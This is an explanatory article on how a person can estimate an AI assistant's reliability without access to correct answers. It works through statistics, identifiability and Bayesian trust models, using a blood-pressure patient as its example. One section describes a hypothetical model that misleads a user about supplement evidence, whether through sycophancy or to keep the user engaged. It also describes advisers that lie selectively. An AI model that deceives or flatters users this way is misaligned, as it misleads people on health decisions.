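# Learning how far to trust an AI adviser without independent ground truth

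## What does it mean to trust an adviser whose answers you cannot check?

An adviser is any source that answers questions, such as a doctor, a friend or a piece of software. It is fairly easy to judge how often an adviser is right when somebody later supplies the correct answers. When nobody does, a person has to judge both the answers and the adviser from the same material. Philosophers who study testimony, statisticians who rate diagnostic tests and psychologists who study advice all work on versions of this problem, and AI assistants have made it an everyday one. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who asked about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other professional.

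Suppose a patient has just started a blood-pressure drug and, over a year, asks an AI assistant 100 yes-or-no questions. Is ibuprofen safe with this drug? Can the drug cause a dry cough? Should a patient who misses a dose take a double dose the next day? The assistant answers every question, but the patient never learns which answers were right. Without knowing that, the patient can't tell how reliable the assistant is, and so can't use its reliability to judge whether the answers are true.

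*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) illustrates this circle with an old task from psychology. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. Someone picks an urn, and you draw chips from it to work out which one it is. If you know the proportions, this is a routine calculation. In the paper's harder version, you don't know the proportions, and you may also be mistaking red for blue. Each chip is then evidence both about which urn was picked and about how much weight to give such chips.

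### One hundred questions, sorted

A report is an answer the adviser gives, and the ground truth is the set of correct answers, known independently of the adviser. Suppose an infallible pharmacist went through the patient's 100 questions afterwards and sorted them.

| | Assistant says yes | Assistant says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer is yes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| True answer is no | 14 | 56 | 70 |
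| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The true answer is yes for 30 of the 100 questions, a base rate of 30%. The assistant got 24 + 56 = 80 of them right, so its reliability, or accuracy, which is the probability that a report is correct, is 80%. Sensitivity is the probability of saying yes when the truth is yes (24 out of 30), and specificity is the probability of saying no when the truth is no (56 out of 70). Both are also 80% here. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, assume this symmetry to keep their model simple, but a real adviser's sensitivity and specificity can differ. An assistant that answered no to everything would get 70 of these questions right but have a sensitivity of zero.

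The patient sees only the bottom row. Thirty-eight yeses and 62 noes do not, on their own, fix the assistant's accuracy.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If the assistant had stated 95% confidence in every answer, it would have been overconfident by 15 points. Overconfidence is common in at least some models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On one hard multiple-choice test, every model in its main comparison had stated confidence well above its accuracy.

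Yes-or-no questions also make it easy to overlook that someone must decide what counts as wrong before any of these numbers can be calculated. For example, they must decide whether the reply "ask your pharmacist" is a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that any failure rate must state which outcomes it counts, because an awkward phrase and materially incorrect advice should not be counted as the same kind of failure.

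### What a report is worth when you know the reliability

If the patient somehow knew the 80% figure, Bayes' rule would settle how far to believe each answer. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the adviser's report if the true answer is yes, divided by the probability of getting the same report if the true answer is no. When the adviser says yes, this ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity).

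If the patient thinks there is a 30% chance that the drug can cause a dry cough, the prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A yes from the assistant has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4, so it raises the odds to about 1.71, a probability of 63%. The counts in the table give the same figure, since the assistant was right 24 of the 38 times it said yes. A no would have lowered the probability from 30% to about 10%.

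So in this case, a yes from an 80% reliable adviser is only 63% likely to be true. In *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, Biedermann (2025) makes the general point about forensic experts and machines that a source's accuracy over many cases differs from the accuracy of one report, and that test data alone do not establish the latter.

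A source's reliability also limits how strongly its report can support a claim, however striking the report is. Biedermann gives the example of a laboratory that reports a DNA match. If the matching profile occurs in a fraction γ of people, and the laboratory reports a match where there is none with probability f, then the likelihood ratio is roughly 1/(γ + f(1 − γ)). If the profile occurs in one person in a billion and the laboratory's false-match rate is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000, and an even rarer profile would barely raise it.

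This calculation depends on the assistant's accuracy, which the patient doesn't know. If the assistant had been 60% accurate, the same yes would have raised the patient's estimate from 30% to only 39%. At 95% accuracy, the estimate would have risen to 89%, and at 50% it would have stayed at 30%.

### Trust is an estimate, reliance is an action

Formal epistemologists, including Merdes and colleagues, often use "trust" to mean a person's estimate of a source's reliability, such as the patient's guess at the unknown 80%. That sense is the most useful for the present problem, though other fields use the word more broadly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

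Trust in an adviser and reliance on it can occur separately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Cost can lead to such reliance. Of the people who used AI for health information, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason. Conversely, a patient may think the assistant is right nine times in ten and still phone the pharmacist about a double dose, because a one-in-ten chance of error is too high for that question. Trust and reliance also depend on different things. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge AI financial advice, familiarity with the scenario was associated with a greater intention to rely on the advice, and less closely with trust in it.

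Raees and Papangelis adopt a demanding definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is a sensible target for an experimenter who knows the correct answers, but it is nearly unattainable for the patient, since someone who could judge each of the assistant's answers would have little need of the assistant. The patient can instead hope for a decent estimate of how often the assistant is right, and some idea of which questions that estimate applies to.

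Satisfaction with an adviser's answers is a poor guide to their accuracy. In a Pew Research Center survey, 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). But a wrong, reassuring answer about a symptom that clears up by itself will feel helpful too.

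### Judging by outcomes and judging by expectations

The obvious way to estimate an adviser's reliability is to compare its reports with answers that later become known, which is called outcome-based estimation. Merdes and colleagues use the example of a pregnancy test, whose sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from its hits and misses once it is clear who was pregnant. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that this method treats the eventual outcome as perfectly reliable, though strictly speaking we infer even pregnancy from a belly and later a baby. They accept that, for practical purposes, one can trust a pregnancy test without this degree of scruple.

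The patient rarely sees an outcome that clearly shows whether the advice was good. Some outcomes come very late. A tenant who asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable may find out only if the landlord sues. The rest are hard to interpret because they could have other causes. A cough that stops after the patient takes the assistant's advice might have stopped anyway.

Following advice can distort the evidence about whether the advice is good. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever early by feeling patients' tongues. The forecasts kept coming true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease. The paper calls a learning environment "wicked" when its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Another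 of its examples is a personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores, and so never sees how the low scorers would have performed. Similarly, when an AI assistant talks a patient out of seeing a doctor, the examination that would have tested the advice never takes place. Collecting more cases may not help, because the same evidence would be missing from each one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people came to trust helpful assistants more than unhelpful ones only when they received feedback.

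When people can't check an adviser's answers against outcomes, they can judge the adviser by how well its answers fit what they already believe, which is called expectation-based estimation. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people use a claim to judge its source as well as the source to judge the claim. One of their test claims was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. A listener who expected a nurse to say "drink plenty" will trust her somewhat less after hearing this, but may also think slightly better of valium because a nurse recommended it. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it relies on the listener's own beliefs, so a correct answer that surprises an ill-informed patient will lower their trust in an AI assistant.

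### Slips, fixed errors and misleading answers

An accuracy of 80% leaves open what the other 20% looks like, and different errors leave different traces.

Some of an AI adviser's errors are random slips. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked AI models the same questions repeatedly and split the errors into variance, where the answers are inconsistent, and bias, where the model keeps favouring one wrong answer. They found that asking again often corrects inconsistent errors. A patient who asks about ibuprofen several times can see signs of such slips without knowing the right answer, because the adviser's answers change.

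A high share of variance in a model's error does not mean, however, that its answers change often. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that this share climbs towards 1 as accuracy improves. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine on every question scores as maximally incoherent, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125.

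Systematic errors are harder to notice. If an assistant has learned an outdated dosing rule, it may give the same wrong answer each time a patient asks, so repeating the question won't reveal the error. The patient needs an outside check, or an adviser with different information, to find the mistake.

Other advisers mislead, meaning that their false reports serve some end. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have learned in training that agreement earns approval, which is the source of sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user already thinks or wants to hear. Or it may have an objective that the false belief advances, such as keeping the user engaged. The user sees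 the same sentence in each case, so separating the explanations takes other evidence, such as whether the answer changes when the incentive to deceive does. Sycophancy is easier to detect, since the answer should shift when the user professes the opposite opinion.

A source that lied every time would be more useful than one that tossed a coin. Merdes and colleagues observe that a systematic liar's reports still depend on the truth. Such a source is anti-reliable, meaning it is wrong more often than chance, and anyone who knew this could treat its reports as evidence for the opposite. With 20% accuracy in the cough example, a yes would lower the patient's probability from 30% to about 10%. But a competent liar does not lie every time. An adviser that was right on 95 questions about side effects and wrong on five about which brand to buy would have an excellent record and still do harm with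 those five answers.

### Reliable about what?

That record looks excellent only because it lumps side effects together with brands. Any single figure for an adviser's reliability combines different kinds of questions in this way, and it can change a good deal with the questions asked. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a mean accuracy of 0.71 in procedural and administrative law, against 0.79 to 0.81 in labour, tax and civil law. The ranking of the models stayed much the same across these areas, but it can change across wider fields. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, compared performance in six domains and found that different models led in law, business and health.

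Accuracy can vary enormously from question to question. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam. The best model got 83% of the unaltered problems right, but accuracy on individual problems across the models ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%. A student who knew only the best model's average would have little idea whether it would get a particular problem right.

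A model's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In the Colombian study, a model that scored 0.86 on multiple-choice questions could be correct on fewer than half of its free-text answers, and most people use an assistant through free text. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) points out that a model may answer one phrasing of a question correctly and fail on another with the same meaning, and that different patterns of success can produce the same average.

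A reliability figure therefore always applies to a class of questions asked in a particular form, and the patient has to decide whether their question belongs to that class. Biedermann describes the same difficulty in court, where lawyers dispute whether a case falls within a method's "range of validation", the conditions under which someone has tested it. A broad class, such as all medical questions, provides plenty of data but may fit the patient's case badly. A narrower class, such as questions about this drug for patients of the same age with the same other prescriptions, fits better but has less data. The narrowest class contains only the patient's current question, which has no track record.

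## What can one adviser's answers reveal about its accuracy?

Suppose the patient keeps asking only yes-or-no questions about blood-pressure drugs, and 38 of the first 100 answers were yes. Would 10,000 answers reveal how accurate the assistant is?

More answers would reduce sampling error. If the assistant says yes in 38 of 100 answers, its long-run rate of yeses could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 48%. With 10,000 answers, the uncertainty would shrink to about one percentage point either way. But the patient wants to know the assistant's accuracy, and even an exact long-run rate of yeses may not determine that.

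A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, calls a model nonidentifiable when several sets of values for its unknowns produce the same distribution of observable data. *Bayesian Identification and Estimation of Growth Mixture Models* traces the idea to early work by Koopmans and Reiersøl, who split inference into two steps, first inferring the distribution behind the data and then inferring the quantities of interest from that distribution. A larger sample helps only with the first step.

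### One number and three unknowns

The assistant can say yes in two ways. The true answer may be yes and the assistant gets it right, which happens on a share πs of the questions, where π is the base rate and s the sensitivity. Or the true answer may be no and the assistant gets it wrong, which happens on a share (1 − π)(1 − c), where c is the specificity. The overall rate of yeses, q, is the sum:

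q = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

With the values from the patient's 100 questions, this is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The patient can find q by counting, but π, s and c are all unknown. Counting the noes adds no information, because their share is 1 − q.

Take an adviser that says yes 60% of the time. At least three very different advisers fit.

| Adviser | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Accuracy |
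|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Biased coin | 60% | 40% | anything | 40% to 60% |

The coin lands on yes 60% of the time whatever the question, so its answers are compatible with any base rate at all.

The adviser's yes-rate, q, is a weighted average of s, the rate at which it says yes when the truth is yes, and 1 − c, the rate at which it says yes when the truth is no. Because an average lies between the numbers that go into it, a yes-rate of 60% implies only that one of these rates is at least 60% and the other is at most 60%.

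With a small number of questions, one can count the possible results. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) considers a classifier that sorts ten items into two categories. Before anyone sees its answers, there are 286 possible results, each specifying how many items truly belong to each category and how many of those the classifier gets right. Once the classifier has put six items in one category and four in the other, only 35 remain. Similarly, if an adviser answers yes six times and no four times, anywhere from none to six of the yeses and from none to four of the noes may be correct, which gives 7 × 5 = 35 combinations. These combinations still include every total score from 0 to 10.

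Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result for language models that label items whose true labels nobody has observed. Without an assumption that the model behaves differently on true and false items, any set of answers is consistent with every base rate from 0 to 100%. Their proof is essentially the biased coin argument. Assuming that the model says yes at least as often to true items as to false ones doesn't help, because a coin says yes equally often to both and so satisfies the assumption. Better statistics can't help either, because any method that always reports a range, and is guaranteed to include the true base rate 95% of the time, must report the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

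Almost everyone rightly believes that a modern AI assistant is more accurate than a coin flip, but their reasons come from tests and experience outside the list of answers.

An adviser's stated confidence doesn't by itself show how accurate it is. An assistant that adds "80% sure" to every answer could be right on 80% of them or on 30%, and the patient would read the same text in both cases. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that any method of measuring calibration that uses only a model's inputs, outputs and internal signals, without correct answers, has a worst-case error that no number of queries can reduce. Because this limit applies to the worst case, someone who already knew something about how the model's confidence behaves could do better.

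### The mirror image

The perfect adviser and the always-wrong adviser illustrate a general symmetry. For any values that fit the answers, replacing π with 1 − π, s with 1 − c, and c with 1 − s leaves the yes-rate unchanged, because the two terms in the equation swap places. For example, the patient's assistant, which is 80% accurate on questions with a base rate of 30%, says yes 38% of the time, as does an assistant that is 20% accurate on questions with a base rate of 70%.

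Statisticians call this ambiguity label switching. It arises in latent class models, which treat the true answer as an unobserved category that the reports depend on. Such a model can divide questions into two categories even when nothing in the data shows which one means "yes".

The usual remedy is to assume that s + c is greater than 1, meaning that the source does better than chance. Gustafson considers this restriction very mild, since one can usually rule out a worse-than-chance test in advance. That seems right for a laboratory test and for an AI assistant's answers as a whole, but the assumption is less safe for the few questions on which an adviser might have an incentive to mislead. The restriction also removes only the twin. A 90% accurate assistant answering questions with a base rate of 35% would also say yes 38% of the time.

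### What the patient's own beliefs add

So far the patient has only counted yeses, but the patient also knows which claims the assistant affirmed and has opinions about some of them. To see what these opinions add, we can assume that the assistant has the same accuracy, a, whether the true answer is yes or no. We can also assume that its errors on different claims are independent, and that the patient's beliefs about the claims are too.

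Let pᵢ be the patient's probability, before asking, that claim i is true. If the assistant affirms the claim, either it is true and the assistant is right, or it is false and the assistant is wrong. The probability of that answer is

pᵢa + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − a)

If the assistant denies the claim, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ swap places. Multiplying these factors over all the claims gives the likelihood of the answers for each possible accuracy. Bayes' rule then shifts the patient's trust towards the accuracies that make the answers more likely.

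If the patient has no idea about any of the claims, every pᵢ is 0.5, and each factor is 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5, whatever a is. The likelihood of n answers is then 0.5ⁿ for every value of a, so no number of answers changes the patient's trust in the assistant. The answers do change the patient's beliefs about the claims, by an amount that depends on the initial trust. Someone who starts out expecting 80% accuracy will end up 80% confident in each answer, without having learned anything about whether 80% was the right figure.

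The assistant's answers can change a patient's trust in it only if the patient already has opinions about the claims. Suppose the patient starts out thinking the assistant is equally likely to be 90% accurate or guessing, and asks it about ten claims.

| Claim | Patient's belief | Answer | Factor if 90% accurate | Factor if guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salty food can raise blood pressure | 0.9 | yes | 0.82 | 0.5 |
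| Blood-pressure drugs can cause dizziness | 0.9 | yes | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Grapefruit can interfere with some drugs | 0.9 | yes | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Take a double dose after missing one | 0.1 | no | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Stop the drug once readings are normal | 0.1 | no | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Ibuprofen is safe with this drug | 0.9 | no | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Four claims the patient knows nothing about | 0.5 each | any | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

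The five answers that fit the patient's beliefs each favour the accurate assistant by a factor of 0.82/0.5 = 1.64. The surprising answer about ibuprofen counts against it, with a ratio of 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. The other four have no effect. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.64⁵ × 0.36, or about 4.3, which raises the probability that the assistant is the accurate one from 50% to 81%.

A second patient gets the same ten answers and shares all these beliefs except two. This patient is 90% sure that one should double up after a missed dose, and 90% sure that one can stop the drug when readings return to normal. Three answers now fit the patient's beliefs and three clash with them, so the product is 1.64³ × 0.36³, or about 0.21. The patient's probability that the assistant is accurate falls from 50% to 17%, even though this patient needs the advice more than the first.

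Neither calculation uses the correct answers, so each patient has learned only how well the assistant's answers fit what the patient already believed. This is a numerical example of expectation-based estimation, which the models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson develop much further.

An apparent exception comes from *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016), which models a long run of testimonies that all report the same kind of event, for example that a ball drawn from an urn was black. Nobody checks the balls, and both the share of white balls and the witnesses' error rate are unknown. As the testimonies accumulate, the estimated error rate falls towards zero, because careless witnesses would have reported a white ball now and then. The testimonies alone therefore seem to prove that the witnesses are reliable.

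This result depends on two assumptions. The first is Palonen's prior, which caps the error rate at 20% and so excludes the possibility that every ball is white and every witness is wrong. If all error rates from 0 to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the average estimate would stay at 50% however many witnesses agreed. The second, which Palonen acknowledges, is that witnesses are equally likely to mistake black for white and white for black. This excludes a witness who says "black" whatever the ball's color. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the AI equivalent, a judge that marks every response as correct and so gives a score of 100% whatever the quality of the responses.

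### Narrowing to a range

The answers may rule out some values of a quantity even when they can't determine it. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when unlimited data would narrow it to a set of possible values, called the identification region, but not to a single value.

Suppose the patient assumes that the assistant's sensitivity and specificity are both at least 70%. Chen and colleagues show how this limits the base rate, π. The assistant must have said yes to at least 70% of the true claims, so 0.7π can't exceed 0.38, the observed share of yeses, and π is at most 54%. It said yes to at most 30% of the false claims, so 0.38 can't exceed π + 0.3(1 − π), and π is at least 11%. Under this assumption, between 11% and 54% of the claims are true, and more answers of the same kind won't narrow that range.

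The initial assumption about the assistant's accuracy has helped the patient learn something about the world, but the patient has learned nothing more about that accuracy. Any accuracy from 70% to 100% is still compatible with 38% of the answers being yes.

A Bayesian also has beliefs about which values within the region are more plausible. We can split the unknowns into the yes-rate, which the data determine, and the rest. Gustafson shows that the data update beliefs about the yes-rate in the ordinary way but, for any given yes-rate, leave beliefs about the rest unchanged. A Bayesian can still learn something about the rest indirectly, because some combinations of sensitivity and specificity can't produce the yes-rate that the data reveal. But *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* points out that two analysts who disagree only about what the data don't determine will predict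 the data equally well. No amount of this kind of data can settle which of them is right.

### A survey without a perfect test

Epidemiologists have to work without ground truth because many infections have no perfect test. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, analysed survey tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm, in 162 Cambodian refugees who had arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Stool examinations were positive for 25% of the refugees and blood tests for 77%, but nobody knew how many were infected.

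One test gives a single observed proportion, but there are three unknowns: the prevalence (the base rate of infection) and the test's sensitivity and specificity. Earlier methods handled this by treating sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. Joseph and colleagues instead asked a panel of tropical disease experts for plausible ranges for both, based on the literature and clinical opinion, and fitted smooth curves to those ranges. They treated all prevalences from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

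Their calculation alternates between two steps. The first randomly draws how many of the positive and negative results came from infected people, given a guess at the prevalence and the test's accuracy. The second draws a new prevalence and accuracy, given those numbers. After 20,000 rounds, the draws show what someone with the experts' initial beliefs should conclude from the survey. The table gives the resulting 95% intervals for each test used alone.

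| | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Stool examination alone** | | |
| Prevalence | 3–98% | 41–98% |
| Sensitivity | 7–47% | 21–47% |
| Specificity | 89–99% | 88–99% |
| **Blood test alone** | | |
| Prevalence | 3–98% | 23–99% |
| Sensitivity | 63–92% | 73–92% |
| Specificity | 31–96% | 22–94% |

The stool examination shows how indirect learning works. The experts were confident that it rarely gave false positives, because a technician has to see the parasite under a microscope. If at most about 10% of uninfected people test positive, but 25% of all people tested do, then the test must detect at least about 25% of infections, allowing for sampling error. The survey therefore ruled out the lowest sensitivities, but it had almost no effect on the belief about specificity that this inference relied on.

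The researchers learned less from the blood test. The experts were unsure how often it wrongly gave a positive result, so a positive rate of 77% could mean widespread infection or many false positives. The interval for its specificity widened slightly.

When Joseph and colleagues treated the blood test's sensitivity and specificity as exactly 80% and 70%, the interval for prevalence shrank from 23–99% to 78–99%. The data were the same, so all the added precision came from assuming that the test's accuracy was known exactly. Using both tests together narrowed the original interval to 52–91%, but this result also depended on the experts' ranges. Widening each range by ten points lowered the bottom of the interval to 41%, and narrowing each by ten points raised it to 58%.

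A patient who wanted to do the same for an AI assistant would need a substitute for the tropical-disease experts, who based their ranges on years of research into these tests in other people.

### When the prior is wrong

With an identifiable quantity, people who start from different beliefs will usually converge as data accumulate, so a poor prior does limited harm. Under partial identification, they may still disagree however much data they collect, and a poor prior can do more harm. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, studies the single imperfect test with floors on its sensitivity and specificity, and a prior that treats all values above the floors as equally likely. A 90% credible interval is a range that should contain the true prevalence with 90% probability, given the prior and the data. The paper examines how often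 such intervals actually contain it.

Averaged over cases drawn from the prior, the interval contains the true prevalence exactly 90% of the time. But for any particular test, the interval settles to a fixed range as the data accumulate, and that range either contains the truth or doesn't. In one set of examples, the prior requires a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 90%, and the test is positive a quarter of the time. If the test's true sensitivity is 75% and its specificity 95%, the chance that the interval contains the true prevalence climbs towards 100% as the sample grows. If they are 71% and 99%, which the prior also allows, the chance slowly falls towards zero.

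In a companion paper, *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Gustafson (2011) finds that the prior's weighting of the values within the region still improves estimates on average. In one example, full updating typically put about 18% more probability density on the true value than cutting off the prior at the edges of the region did. But this average is again taken over cases drawn from the prior, so it measures the benefit to someone whose prior was already a fair description of the world.

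Simulations in Gustafson's 2005 paper show both outcomes. In each simulated survey, 2,000 people took two imperfect tests, whose results alone could not identify the prevalence. The analyst believed that every sensitivity and specificity was around 82%, give or take eight points. When the true values lay between 75% and 90%, the estimated prevalence was typically within two points of the truth. When one test's specificity was 65%, the typical error was between seven and eight points, and an interval that should have contained the true prevalence 80% of the time did so in only 4% of the surveys.

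## Can beliefs about the facts and about the adviser be updated together?

The ten-claim calculation tracked only the patient's trust in the assistant. But if the assistant says something the patient had thought unlikely, such as that eating liquorice can raise blood pressure, the patient's opinion of the claim should change too. Philosophers have built Bayesian models that revise both beliefs at once, as Collins and colleagues found people tend to do. The two best-known models define an unreliable source differently.

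### A perfect source or a coin

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* describes a model that also appears in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. A source is either perfect and always reports the truth, or a randomiser whose answers are unrelated to the truth, and the listener doesn't know which. Let p be the listener's belief that the claim is true, t the listener's trust (here, the probability that the source is perfect), and g the probability that a randomiser would say yes.

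A yes can come from a perfect source reporting a true claim, with probability pt, or from a randomiser that happens to say yes, with probability (1 − t)g. The total probability of a yes is therefore D = pt + (1 − t)g, and Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the claim = p(t + (1 − t)g) / D

new trust = pt / D

If the patient gives the liquorice claim a 10% chance, sets trust in the assistant at 0.7 and thinks a randomiser would say yes half the time, D is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. The patient's belief in the claim rises to 0.085/0.22, or 39%, and trust falls to 0.07/0.22, or 0.32. Liquorice can raise blood pressure, so the assistant's answer was correct, yet it reduced the patient's trust by more than half.

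Real advisers are neither oracles nor coins. But *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005), which discusses 21 models of this kind, stresses that a model represents what we know about a source, which may differ from how the source behaves. On this reading, the coin stands for what the patient doesn't know about how a bad assistant arrives at its answers. To the patient, a mixture of the two types also looks like an ordinary adviser who is sometimes wrong. With a trust of 0.7 and a fair coin, the patient expects a correct answer 85% of the time.

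The result depends heavily on g, the probability that a careless assistant says yes. A yes raises trust if p, the patient's prior probability that yes is correct, is greater than g, and lowers it if p is smaller. If a careless assistant would say yes to only one such question in ten, a yes to the liquorice question leaves trust at 0.7 and raises the patient's belief to 73%, because a careless assistant would seldom give that answer.

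Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second piece of apparent support can lower belief in a hypothesis. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that a batch of the drug was contaminated. If it was, each country that sold it has a 20% chance of having recalled it, and if it wasn't, a 1% chance. The patient's trust in the assistant and g are both 0.5. The assistant says that Germany has recalled the batch, and the patient's belief in contamination rises to 58%. It then says that Japan has too, and the belief drops back to 54%. Recalls in both countries were unlikely even if the batch was contaminated, whereas an assistant answering at random would say yes both times a quarter of the time. The patient's trust therefore falls to 0.07, and neither report now does much to support contamination.

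### A scale from always wrong to always right

Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, proposed a model in 2011 in which reliability is a matter of degree. The listener spreads belief over every accuracy a from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), using a curve f(a) whose height shows how plausible each accuracy is. Trust is the average of this curve, m. When the source affirms a claim, the two updates, as von Sydow and colleagues set them out, are

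new belief in the claim = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m))

new f(a) = f(a) × (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)) / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m))

The ten-claim table used the factor pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) to compare a 90% accurate assistant with one that guesses. Olsson's model applies the same factor to every possible accuracy at once.

Suppose the patient's initial beliefs about the assistant's accuracy follow a beta(2,1) distribution, a straight line rising from zero at "always wrong" to its highest point at "always right". The average accuracy is 0.67, with a one-in-four chance that the assistant is wrong more often than right. After the liquorice answer, the patient's belief in the claim rises from 10% to 18%, and trust, measured as average accuracy, falls from 0.67 to 0.55. The most likely accuracy drops from 100% to 56%.

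| | Bovens–Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | 10% → 39% | 10% → 18% |
| Trust | 0.70 → 0.32 | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| Expected accuracy on a new question | 85% → 66% | 67% → 55% |

The two patients end up with different beliefs in the claim only because they started out expecting different accuracies. If the Olsson patient had also started out expecting 85% accuracy, their belief in the claim would have risen to 39% in that model too.

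The models differ more deeply over sources that are worse than chance. A Bovens–Hartmann listener can at worst decide that a source is useless. In Olsson's model, trust can fall below 0.5, and a yes from the source then counts against the claim. Collins and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hears a used-car dealer praise one car and takes that as a reason to prefer the other. Merdes and colleagues find this flexibility useful but also troubling, because the listener's prior beliefs can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim.

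Both models also assume that, before any report, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are unrelated. That is reasonable for a question about liquorice, but it would fail if the patient asked the assistant whether AI assistants give accurate medical advice.

### All the answers together, or one at a time

A single report is simple to handle in either model. With several reports on the same claim, we must decide what to carry over from each report to the next. Joint updating treats all the reports as one body of evidence. Sequential updating revises belief and trust after the first report, then uses the two new figures as the starting point for the second.

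The results can differ a great deal. The table shows the results of the Bovens–Hartmann model when the patient asks about liquorice twice, again starting from a belief of 10% and a trust of 0.7, and assuming that a randomiser tosses a coin for each answer.

| Answers | Joint: belief | Joint: trust | Sequential: belief | Sequential: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 53% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.27 |
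| Yes, no | 10% | 0 | 25% | 0.36 |
| No, yes | 10% | 0 | 16% | 0.14 |

A perfect source can't contradict itself, so under joint updating a yes and a no, in either order, reduce trust to zero and return belief to 10%. Under sequential updating, the order matters. A patient who hears yes and then no ends up trusting the assistant more (0.36) than after the yes alone (0.32), because the no fits what the patient still mostly believes.

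The sequential method goes wrong because, after the first yes, it carries forward only the overall probabilities that the claim is true (39%) and that the assistant is perfect (32%). This loses the connection between the two. If the claim is true, there is an 82% chance that the assistant is perfect, and if the claim is false, there is no chance, because a perfect assistant would not have said yes.

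Merdes and colleagues conclude that only joint updating is fully rational in the standard Bayesian sense, but they consider it unrealistic because they think a person would have to remember every past report and recalculate from the beginning. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, however, the patient could get the same result without remembering past reports, by keeping four probabilities, one for each combination of a true or false claim with a perfect or random source, and updating them after each answer. Few people do this in their heads, but a computer could do it easily.

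### Why the starting trust never washes out

A problem with updating both beliefs together is that the final belief still depends on the initial trust in the adviser, no matter how many reports arrive about a single claim.

Olsson's model with the beta(2,1) curve illustrates this. If a source says yes n times and no k times about one claim, joint updating multiplies the odds of the claim by (n + 1)/(k + 1). Suppose that 80% of the answers are yes. After 100 answers the factor is 81/21, or about 3.9, and after 1,000 it is 801/201, still just under 4. A patient who began at 50% will never get much past 80% because of the mirror-image ambiguity. The answers could come from an 80% accurate source and a true claim, or from a 20% accurate source and a false one, and the patient's starting curve makes the first source four times as plausible as the second.

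Another patient might start with the same average trust of 0.67 but hold it more firmly, with a beta(6,3) curve that is more concentrated around the average. The same answers would eventually raise this patient's confidence from 50% to 98%. Someone who knew the source was 80% accurate would be practically certain after a few dozen answers.

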